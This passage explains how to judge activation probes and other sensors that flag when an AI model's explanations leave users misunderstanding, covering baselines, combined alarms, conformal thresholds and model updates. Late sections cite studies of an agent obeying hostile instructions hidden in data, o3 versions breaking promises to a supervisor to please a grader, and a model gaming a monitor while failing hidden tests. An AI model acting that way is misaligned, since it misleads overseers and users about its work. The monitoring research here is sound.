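*How High Is 0.6?*, by Pranjal Garg, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The *floor* is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs, such as word counts, already achieves. The *ceiling* is the best score that anyone could achieve from the full input. The *headroom* is the gap between them, and the share of it that the probe recovers is

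U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Two probes with the same score can recover very different shares:

| | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | Headroom | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording gives a lot away | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Wording gives nothing away | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

A probe can score below the floor, which makes U negative. The floor depends on which inputs count as simple, so the company should choose those inputs before it sees the probe's score. For the backup case, the inputs should include facts about the script, because some scripts mislead nearly everyone.

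The headroom disappears if nearly everyone misunderstands some scripts and nobody misunderstands the others, because the script alone then predicts the outcome and the floor rises to the ceiling. It also disappears if the engineers' messages contain no trace of what they know, which lowers the ceiling to the floor. The earlier example, where 200 of 1,000 engineers mentioned being new to the database, had no headroom either, because a classifier that looked for that one remark would reach the best possible AUROC of about 0.72.

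A drop in a probe's score can also wrongly suggest that a model represents something less well. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, then probed them for a quantity needed in an intermediate step. When the data became noisier, U barely changed, going from 0.78 to 0.82, even though the share of variation that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. If the company's probe gets worse after engineers start writing shorter messages, the messages may contain less information, in which case retraining the probe would not help.

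The ceiling is usually the hardest part to estimate. For published probes on language models, Garg set it to 1, which can only make a positive U smaller. The company could instead fine-tune a strong language model on full transcripts and use its score as the ceiling. That estimate will tend to be too low, which makes U too high.

### The user-attribute probes against word counts

Garg applied this method to the probes that Chen, Wu and colleagues had trained to detect a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The *reading probes* used activations after the added sentence about the user, while the *control probes* used activations at the end of the user's message. The floor was a classifier that used only words, word pairs and short runs of characters from the same conversations.

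| | Text classifier (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All four control probes did worse than the text classifier, although the differences for gender and socioeconomic status are within the margin of error. The reading probes did about as well as the classifier. There is so little room to improve on the classifier that U exaggerates small differences. For example, the control probe for education was only about four points below the floor, but its U was −1.17. Garg therefore compares the raw scores rather than U.

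The text classifier did almost as well with only the user's messages, so the clues were in what the invented users wrote. Some of these clues came from the writing style of the model that played the users. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama 2, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, depending on the attribute.

The published accuracies therefore can't establish whether the chatbot has a model of its user. The conversations were meant to reveal each attribute, so a probe would score about the same whether it detected a real user model or only telltale words. Distinguishing the two would require conversations without such words. The editing experiments, such as the one about flights to Hawaii, are separate evidence, because word counts cannot explain why the chatbot's answers changed.

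### Where activations add more than words

How much a probe gains over a text classifier depends on the property being detected. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares how well the two detect sycophantic replies, which tell users what they want to hear. The probes' AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher in Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 higher in Llama. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), using activations to predict whether an answer would be correct helped by at most about three percentage points, which is within the noise.

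The gains are larger when meaning depends on how words combine. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for distinguishing positive from negative sentiment using activations, compared with 0.83 using word counts, which are unreliable for phrases such as "not bad". *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts questions into six levels by the kind of thinking they require. Probes identified the correct level 90% of the time, compared with 73% for word counts.

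Detecting misunderstandings may be more like detecting sentiment than detecting sycophancy. "So we can always undo it" and "So can we always undo it?" contain the same words, but the first states a false belief and the second asks whether it is true. A count of single words cannot distinguish them, but a language model very likely can.

A probe's advantage may also depend on when it reads the activations. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to act or hold back, probes were only modestly better than a text classifier before the model reasoned about the decision, but substantially better afterwards. The classifier had only the prompt, though, so one that also had the written reasoning might have achieved part of that gain.

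### Activations against the model's own answer

The company could also ask the model, so the probe has to improve on the model's answers. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right 50% of the time. Yet a probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data.

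Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was also in the model's output scores. Before a model writes a word, it computes a score for every word it could write. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the score for "NO" from the score for "YES". This *margin*, which requires no training to compute, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. It was generally lower for invalid conclusions but positive in all 1,200 cases, so the model always wrote "YES". Moving the cut-off for "YES" by a single fitted amount raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect, and letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%.

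| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In the larger models, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to about 0.01. The largest model's written answers were worse than the mid-sized model's because 113 of them contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

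A generator that reports "understood" in all 1,000 conversations might have the same fault. Before building a probe, the company should check the probability the generator gave to "no" in each conversation. If the company expects about 10% of engineers to misunderstand, it could flag the 100 conversations where that probability is highest. The generator should be asked to answer in plain words rather than codes, because the margins of larger models sometimes ranked the conclusions almost exactly backwards when the answers were arbitrary letters. If the generator has misjudged the engineer, though, the probability of "no" will also be wrong.

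The probe's lead was largest when a small model had partly worked out the answer. In a second task, the 0.6-billion-parameter model had to judge whether an ant would end up at a stated position after a series of moves. On short paths, the probe scored 0.704 and the margin scored 0.587. On longer paths, both scored close to chance, presumably because the model had not worked out the position at all.

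When models wrote their own conclusions, simple features of the visible text predicted correctness better than activations did. In the 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the activations. These models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. The engineer's message reads well, so features of this kind probably wouldn't detect its omission.

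In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took fifty questions and averaged the difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers. They then scored new answers by how far their activations lay along the resulting direction. They report that, in five models, this picked the right answer to factual questions up to 32 percentage points more often than a simple baseline, choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability.

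On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the lead was even larger, at 38 to 52 points. The probabilities may have been a poor guide there because a false answer can be the most probable one when many people have written it. But Armstrong and colleagues fitted the direction to fifty labelled questions and used the probabilities without adjusting them. A lead over such a simple baseline doesn't show that activations would beat the best available method based on the model's output.

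The TruthfulQA result could matter for the backup case, because "the script includes a backup step, so you can undo the change" is also a natural thing to write. But the direction was trained on answers labelled right or wrong, so to get a similar advantage, the company would need labels for what the engineers understood.

A probe that does worse than another method can still improve on it by catching different errors. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this by combining the two:

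gain = AUROC(output and activations) − AUROC(output alone).

The output side included the question, the answer's text, the probabilities of its words, and the agreement between repeated answers. On cybersecurity questions, adding activations raised the AUROC by about 0.004 when the models had to recall catalogue numbers and by about 0.039 when the questions were multiple-choice. The first gain was small partly because there was little room for improvement. For one of the two models, the catalogue number alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98.

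Some of the signal seems to exist only in the activations. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for the confidence visible in the output removed 60.3% of a probe's signal on average across 14 models, but that the rest could not be recovered from the output. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that simple models trained on a language model's activations, with only a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated less common economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did. Probes therefore seem most useful when the model has relevant information that its answer does not express well, and least useful when the answer or the text already reveals the error.

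### Predicting an error before the answer

A sensor that could detect a bad explanation while the assistant was still writing it would be especially useful. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested whether activations early in a model's reasoning reveal a coming error. The model, Ouro-RLTT, runs its layers four times for every token and was answering invented logic questions. Kirin's probe used the activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test covered only replies that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a text classifier given the question and the same 48 tokens, and 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own words.

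Kirin then looked for simpler explanations. A small language model fine-tuned on the same text reached 0.770, slightly higher than the probe. But that result depended on how the replies were labelled. When Kirin labelled each reply by the first answer it stated rather than the last, the small model fell to 0.523, while the probe still reached 0.777.

The difficulty of the questions explained more. On 1,164 new questions, a predictor using the model's confidence and a few facts about the question, such as how many steps the proof needed, scored 0.681, and the probe scored 0.683. Combining the two raised the score to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from just below zero to 0.109.

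The probe did not rely on question difficulty alone. Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But a classifier that counted words was right in 75% of the same pairs. On school mathematics and another version of the model, the probe was indistinguishable from guessing in such pairs.

For a probe of understanding, the equivalent of Kirin's pairs is a comparison between engineers who read the same script.

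### Checks for a probe of understanding

The company should first train the text classifier on the same conversations and labels as the probe, holding out the same engineers and scripts. It should then add a stronger text model, such as a small fine-tuned language model, and facts about the script, such as its length. Finally, it should combine these with the probe and measure how much the probe improves the score. At this step, early versions of Kirin's study mistakenly compressed 24,576 activations together with a handful of text features. The text features got almost no weight, so the combined score was practically the same as the probe's. Compressing only the activations avoids this.

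A small lead can easily be due to luck. With 100 misunderstandings in 1,000 conversations, an AUROC of 0.78 is uncertain by about 0.055 either way. Comparing the probe and the classifier on the same conversations makes the difference between them less uncertain. But each engineer contributes 20 conversations, so the calculation should resample engineers rather than conversations. The company should also choose the probe's layer without using the final test conversations, as *Why2Speak* does, because the layer that happens to do best on the test will look better than it is.

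To find out what the probe can achieve without any real information about the engineers, the company shuffles the labels among engineers who read the same script, then retrains and retests the probe. Within each script, the AUROC should now average about 0.5. If it is clearly higher, the test is faulty. The AUROC across all scripts can still be above 0.5, and the excess measures how much the probe gains from recognising difficult scripts. One shuffle is not enough, but if the real probe beats all of 999 shuffled ones, luck is unlikely to explain the result.

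The probe also has to work on engineers whose wording doesn't reveal their level. Villuri and colleagues included false conclusions worded almost exactly like the true ones, and their probe still reached an AUROC of about 0.90 on these. The company could pair an engineer who understood a script with one who read the same script and didn't understand it, choosing pairs to whom the text classifier gave about the same score. One might have asked "Where does the script put the backup?" and the other "Where should the script put the backup?" The second question suggests that the engineer knows she has a choice. If the probe ranks 30 of 40 such pairs correctly, and no engineer appears in more than one pair, the chance of doing at least that well by guessing is about one in a thousand.

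Testing on new topics shows whether the probe depends on familiar vocabulary. *How High Is 0.6?* gives an example from probes that detect whether a statement is true. A text classifier trained on statements comparing two numbers was 97% to 99% accurate on more statements of that kind, but only 49% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. The published probes, trained on the same comparisons, were 97% accurate on the translations. The company could train on database scripts and test on network settings. If the probe and the text classifier both do no better than chance on the network settings, the probe had probably learned the vocabulary of databases. The tests should also vary input length, because *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones.

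The last check is to edit the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the assistant starts or stops explaining the option. Passing the other checks does not guarantee that the edit will have this effect. Kirin chose directions in seven ways, several of them based on probes, and none consistently changed how often the model succeeded. If the edit has no effect, the probe can still work as an alarm, since an alarm only has to predict misunderstandings. But the company should not then claim that the probe has found the assumption that led the assistant to leave out the explanation.

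### Choosing between a probe and a text classifier

The text classifier should be the default. Counting words takes almost no compute, works with any assistant, and needs no access to the model's weights. The company can also keep using the classifier with a new version of the assistant, though it should test the classifier again. A probe depends on the activations of one model, so it usually has to be retrained, and always retested, when the weights change.

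Probes do cost far less than a second language model that reads every conversation. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and put their cost at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's, because the activations already exist. Their best probes were about as accurate as the language models they tested. If the company has a lot of traffic and would otherwise need a strong language model to read conversations, this saving could be reason enough to use a probe.

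A company that rents its assistant usually can't read the activations but may be able to get some of the output scores. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked models whether an image contained a particular object. The scores for the most likely next words, including the top 20 that many providers expose, also revealed details that were not part of the question, such as the object's material. Nobody seems to have tested whether such scores also reveal what a user understands, but trying it would take little effort.

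These considerations lead to a simple rule:

1. If the company can't read the activations, it should use a text classifier and add whatever output scores are available.
2. If it can read them but the probe adds nothing measurable for new engineers and new scripts, it should still use the text classifier.
3. If the probe adds something but a fine-tuned reader adds as much, it should choose the one that costs less to run and maintain.
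4. If the probe adds something that no reader of the text does, it should use both the probe and the text classifier, provided that the extra catches are worth the upkeep.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 approvals involve a misunderstanding. The text classifier catches 50 of them, and adding the probe raises this to 54 at the same false-alarm rate. If each missed misunderstanding wastes a day's work, the probe saves four days per 1,000 approvals. If every new version of the assistant requires ten days of new tests and training, the probe is worthwhile only if engineers make more than 2,500 approvals between versions.

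This calculation applies to a probe used as an alarm. A probe for what the generator assumed can be worth keeping even if it catches no extra misunderstandings, because it helps the company decide whether to correct the assumption or rewrite the message. That use requires the editing check, because correcting an assumption that doesn't affect the assistant's reply would leave the engineer with the same explanation.

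## Combining sensors, setting the alarm and keeping it honest

Suppose the company now has two sensors, a separate judge that reads the transcript and a probe on the generator's activations, and each misses 20% of misunderstandings. If the miss rates are m₁ and m₂, and φ is the correlation between the misses, the share of misunderstandings that both sensors miss is

m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

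This has the same form as the earlier formula for false claims that two judges both accept. If the misses are independent, φ is 0 and 4% of misunderstandings get past both sensors. If φ is 0.5, the share is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. Out of 100 misunderstandings, the judge misses 20. The probe catches 16 of those 20 if the misses are independent, but only 8 if φ is 0.5.

A less accurate second sensor can therefore be the better choice. If it misses 30% of misunderstandings, independently of the judge, the two together miss only 6%.

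The company also has to decide whether one flag is enough for an alarm. The table assumes each sensor has a false-alarm rate of 10% and that the false alarms have the same correlation as the misses. The two correlations can differ, so the company should measure both.

| | Misses, φ = 0 | Misses, φ = 0.5 | False alarms, φ = 0 | False alarms, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either sensor flags | 4% | 12% | 19% | 14.5% |
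| Alarm only if both flag | 36% | 28% | 1% | 5.5% |

### Estimating the correlation

To estimate φ, the company runs both sensors on conversations in which a test has shown that the user misunderstood. It counts the failures that both sensors miss (a), that only the first misses (b), that only the second misses (c) and that both catch (d). Then

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

With 100 failures and counts of 12, 8, 8 and 72, φ is 0.5. With 25 failures and counts of 3, 2, 2 and 18, φ is also 0.5, but the estimate is much less certain. If the second sensor had caught just one of the three shared misses, φ would be 0.33. Based on this smaller sample, the true share of failures that both sensors miss could be from about 3% to 31%.

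Even a single sensor's detection rate is hard to estimate precisely from few failures. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors on an AI agent that sometimes obeyed hostile instructions hidden in the data it read. One monitor caught 22 of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 41% to 74%.

The failures must also include some that neither sensor flagged. If the company tests engineers only after an alarm, it never sees a shared miss, so a is 0 and the formula gives a φ of zero or less, however often the sensors fail together. It has to test a random sample of engineers as well. If 5% of them misunderstand, finding 100 failures takes about 2,000 tests. It would be quicker to recruit engineers for a study using scripts that about half of readers misunderstand, though the sensors' misses may overlap differently on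 those scripts than in ordinary use.

### Why most first alarms are false

Suppose the assistant sends 1,000 replies, and 50 of them cause a misunderstanding. A sensor that detects 80% of misunderstandings and has a 10% false-alarm rate catches 40 of the 50 and also flags 95 of the other 950 replies. Only 40 of its 135 alarms, or about 30%, are real.

The software can respond to each alarm by asking the user a comprehension question. Suppose the question detects 90% of misunderstandings and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and that its errors are independent of the sensor's.

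| | Questions asked | Misunderstandings caught (of 50) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor alone | 0 | 40 | 95 |
| Question after every turn | 1,000 | 45 | about 48 |
| Question only after an alarm | 135 | 36 | about 5 |

With both stages, about 88% of the remaining alarms are real. The engineers answer a question after 13.5% of turns. At 30 seconds each, the questions take just over an hour of their time, compared with more than eight hours for a question after every turn. But the two stages together miss 14 misunderstandings, nine more than asking every time.

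False alarms in the two stages may also be correlated. An engineer who writes very short messages may trigger the sensor because she shows few signs of knowing the script, and then fail the question because her answer leaves out a step she considers obvious. If the correlation is 0.3, about 23 false alarms remain, instead of the 5 expected if the stages were independent.

The company also has to decide what counts as one false alarm. Gao points out that if a sensor has a 5% false-alarm rate per turn and its errors are independent, it raises at least one false alarm in 40% of ten-turn conversations where nothing goes wrong. At 10% per turn, it does so in 65%. If the errors are not independent, the rate per turn does not determine the rate per conversation. An engineer who approves one change after ten turns cares about false alarms per approval, so the company should set its limit per approval.

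### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that gave 10% false alarms in testing may give more in use, because the test sample happened to trigger unusually few. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) allows for this with conformal risk control. Its CRC Monitor uses a separate verifier model to score an output's safety at every step.

1. Collect n conversations in which a test showed that the user understood.
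2. Have the verifier score every turn, and record the lowest score in each conversation.
3. For a possible threshold λ, count the conversations whose lowest score is below λ, and call this number k. These would be false alarms.
4. Choose the highest λ for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the limit on false alarms.
5. In use, raise an alarm as soon as a score falls below λ.

With 100 conversations and a limit of 10%, k can be at most 9. The added 1 is the safety margin, since the raw rate alone would allow 10.

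This guarantee holds on average over all the sets of conversations the company might have collected. For about 45% of such sets of 100, the true false-alarm rate would be above 10%, though usually not by much. A company that wants more certainty can require 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit. Schirmer and colleagues offer a version of their monitor with this guarantee. Gao's method, which gives the same kind of guarantee, lets the threshold flag only 4 of the 100 conversations.

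A stricter limit on false alarms needs more data. For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, Gao's method requires at least 59 independent sound cases. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that 59 sound cases in a row would raise no alarm is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. With fewer cases, even flagging none of them isn't enough to show that a threshold meets the limit. One of Gao's experiments had only 23, so the monitor had to stay switched off, which is why it raised no false alarms.

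Both guarantees assume that the conversations used to set the threshold resemble the ones the sensor later checks. In the hostile-instructions test, Gao set thresholds to limit false alarms to 10%, but the two monitors that used the probe's main reading raised them in 18.7% and 20% of new cases. If the old and new cases were alike, the monitor that used the probe alone would have a rate as high as it did only about twice in a thousand times by chance. A company that sets its threshold on database scripts and then uses the sensor for network settings could have the same problem.

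A limit on false alarms also does not guarantee that the sensor catches anything. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts by the agent, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit it caught none of the 38 cases. The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many with far more false alarms than the company would accept.

### How well the method worked

Schirmer and colleagues tested the CRC Monitor on mathematics solutions and harmful conversations, and its false-alarm rates stayed within the limits. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* reports that, with false alarms limited to 20%, the monitor caught about 80% of the wrong solutions written by Mistral-7B, a small model, and about 75% of those written by Claude Haiku 4.5. It usually raised these alarms before the solution was half finished.

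The same limit on false alarms can still produce alarms that differ greatly in how often they are real. Claude solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 26%. If the monitor raised as many false alarms as the limit allows on 1,000 solutions from each, 29% of its alarms about Claude would be real, compared with 92% of those about Mistral. As the assistant improves, the company should expect a larger share of the monitor's alarms to be false, even if the sensor works as well as before.

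The quality of the verifier matters more than the method for setting the threshold. With a verifier trained for the task, the monitor caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs in one dataset. In another, with a general-purpose verifier, it caught 32%, while a more complex rival method caught 54%. Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the mathematics verifier with the generator's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation to collect. At a limit of about 30%, this change reduced detection from over 90% to around 50%.

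The company can instead set a limit on misses, by applying the same calculation to conversations in which users misunderstood, and accept whatever false-alarm rate results. This seems the better choice for a script that deletes data, where a miss does far more harm than an unnecessary question. But this method needs labelled failures, which are much scarcer than sound cases.

### What to do when the alarm goes off

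The software should usually respond to an alarm by first asking the engineer a question, because an alarm that is right 30% of the time is too weak to justify telling her she has misunderstood. If her answer confirms the problem, the software can have the assistant rephrase its message. If nobody can undo the change, the software should also slow her down, for instance by withholding the "approve" button until she has recovered the column in a test database. If she fails a second question, it should bring in a colleague who has used the backup option.

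Acting on alarms can do harm even when the sensor is good. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict when an AI agent would fail at a task, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On questions that required several steps of research, undoing actions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%. It left another agent's rate unchanged at 70.3%.

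Vasudev and colleagues explain this with three numbers. Let p be the share of tasks that would fail without an intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention fixes, and d the share of would-be successes that it spoils. The success rate then changes by pr − (1 − p)d, so intervening helps only if

p > d / (r + d).

They recommend estimating these numbers in a pilot of about 50 tasks, run with and without the intervention.

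The same calculation applies to explanations. Suppose a rewritten message corrects 70% of the engineers who misunderstood and confuses 10% of those who understood, perhaps by making them think the backup never works. Rewriting corrects more engineers than it confuses only if more than 12.5% of its readers had misunderstood. If the software rewrote the message for all 1,000 turns, 5% of which involve a misunderstanding, it would correct 35 engineers and confuse 95. If it rewrote the message only after the sensor's 135 alarms, it would correct 28 and confuse about 10. If it also waited for a wrong answer to the question, it would correct about 25 and confuse almost no one.

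An engineer can read a message for the first time only once, so the company's pilot has to compare two groups. It could randomly give flagged engineers either the old message or the rewritten one, using scripts that do no lasting damage, and then test both groups.

The repair also needs checking, because the generator writes it and may leave out the option again. The software should state in the generator's prompt what she got wrong, have a separate judge compare the new message with the script, and then ask her a different question. Repeating the old question would mostly test whether she remembers the correction.

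With the numbers above, the two stages confirm 36 misunderstandings and the rewrite corrects about 25 of them. Without another check, the remaining 11 engineers would approve the change. A second question that detects 90% of misunderstandings would catch about 10 of these 11, if its misses are independent of the first question's.

### Showing the reading to the user

The company could also show the engineer the sensor's reading and let her judge it. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested such a display at MIT with 246 participants. It showed six traits of a chatbot, such as empathy and sycophancy, calculated from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

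Each participant chatted with one version of the chatbot for ten minutes without the display, then with another version. For the second chat, one group again had no display, another had a chart computed once from the chatbot's instructions, and the third had a chart that changed after every message. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot on each trait. The researchers measured *calibration error*, the typical distance between a participant's ratings and the average scores computed from the activations.

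People without a display had errors of about 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1. Errors were 0.36 standard deviations lower with either display than without one, and 0.32 standard deviations lower with the live chart than with the static one. Only the group that never had a display became more confident in its ability to predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, and it did not become more accurate.

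These gains are modest, and the measure favours the display because the correct answers are the display's own numbers. One participant ignored the live chart, read the replies and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. Karny and colleagues count this as a large error because the activation score was negative, although they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. The participant may have judged the text correctly. The researchers also studied only one small model and did not register their hypotheses in advance.

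The display showed what the chatbot was like, not what its user had understood. Displaying the assistant's assumption that she knows the option would be more useful to the engineer. People may also like a display without acting on it. In MIT's *3 Questions*, a researcher says an earlier version increased users' trust but did not fundamentally change how they designed their chatbots.

### When a sensor becomes a training target

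Sensors that start out independent of the generator can lose that independence, most directly when a developer rewards the assistant whenever the sensor's output suggests that the user understood. The assistant may then learn to explain better, or it may learn to produce whatever scores well on the sensor, which could make the sensor's output uninformative.

Models can learn to favour what they think a grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its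 supervisor.

| | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor used after release as a grader, so an assistant with this tendency might try to satisfy the sensor rather than inform the engineer. The run included no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks, so the figures don't describe the released o3. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common.

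A good sensor reading after training is weak evidence that the model's behaviour has improved. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained a model to write code and penalised it according to a monitor's score of its reasoning. In three runs that differed only in random seed, the median score ended at zero, the best possible value. Yet the model wrote code that passed the visible test but failed hidden ones in 16% of its answers in one run, 88% in another and 94% in the third.

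The company's equivalent of the hidden tests is a comprehension test that nobody uses for training. Suppose training cuts the alarm rate from 13.5% to 6%. If tests of 400 randomly chosen engineers found 20 misunderstandings before training and 19 afterwards, the explanations have probably not improved much and the sensor now misses more misunderstandings.

Choosing between versions of the assistant creates a weaker form of the same pressure. If the company tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest alarms, it may have picked the prompt that produces the clearest explanations, or the one whose faults the sensor is worst at detecting. It should compare the leading prompts with the same reserved test.

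### Updates and stored tests

A probe can also fail if the generator is updated but the probe is not. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety-related properties on two small models, updated the models and tested the old probes again. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70.

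The information had usually moved rather than disappeared, since new probes trained on the updated models recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. Duan also found a repair that needs no new labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models, fits a transformation that maps the new activations onto the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although Duan counted a case as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70.

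After such a repair, the company has to set the threshold again, because its guarantee applied to the old scores. It also has to estimate φ again, because a repair such as fine-tuning the judge and the generator on the same new data could make them miss more of the same failures, even if each became more accurate.

Stored conversations cannot settle any of this, because they contain the old generator's mistakes, and a model that judges its own work can look much better on stored examples than on what it has just written. The test also has to match how the software uses the sensor. In one of Zhou and Tao's experiments, a probe passed its test when it read the activations at the end of the code. But during training, the software read them after an extra exchange, where the probe's score was close to zero from the first recorded step, so it gave no useful warning.

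Each new version of the assistant therefore needs new conversations and tests of real users. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, the company needs to test at least 59 engineers who understood, plus enough who misunderstood to measure how often the alarm misses them. Until it has these results, it should ask every engineer a question before an irreversible change, whether or not the alarm goes off.
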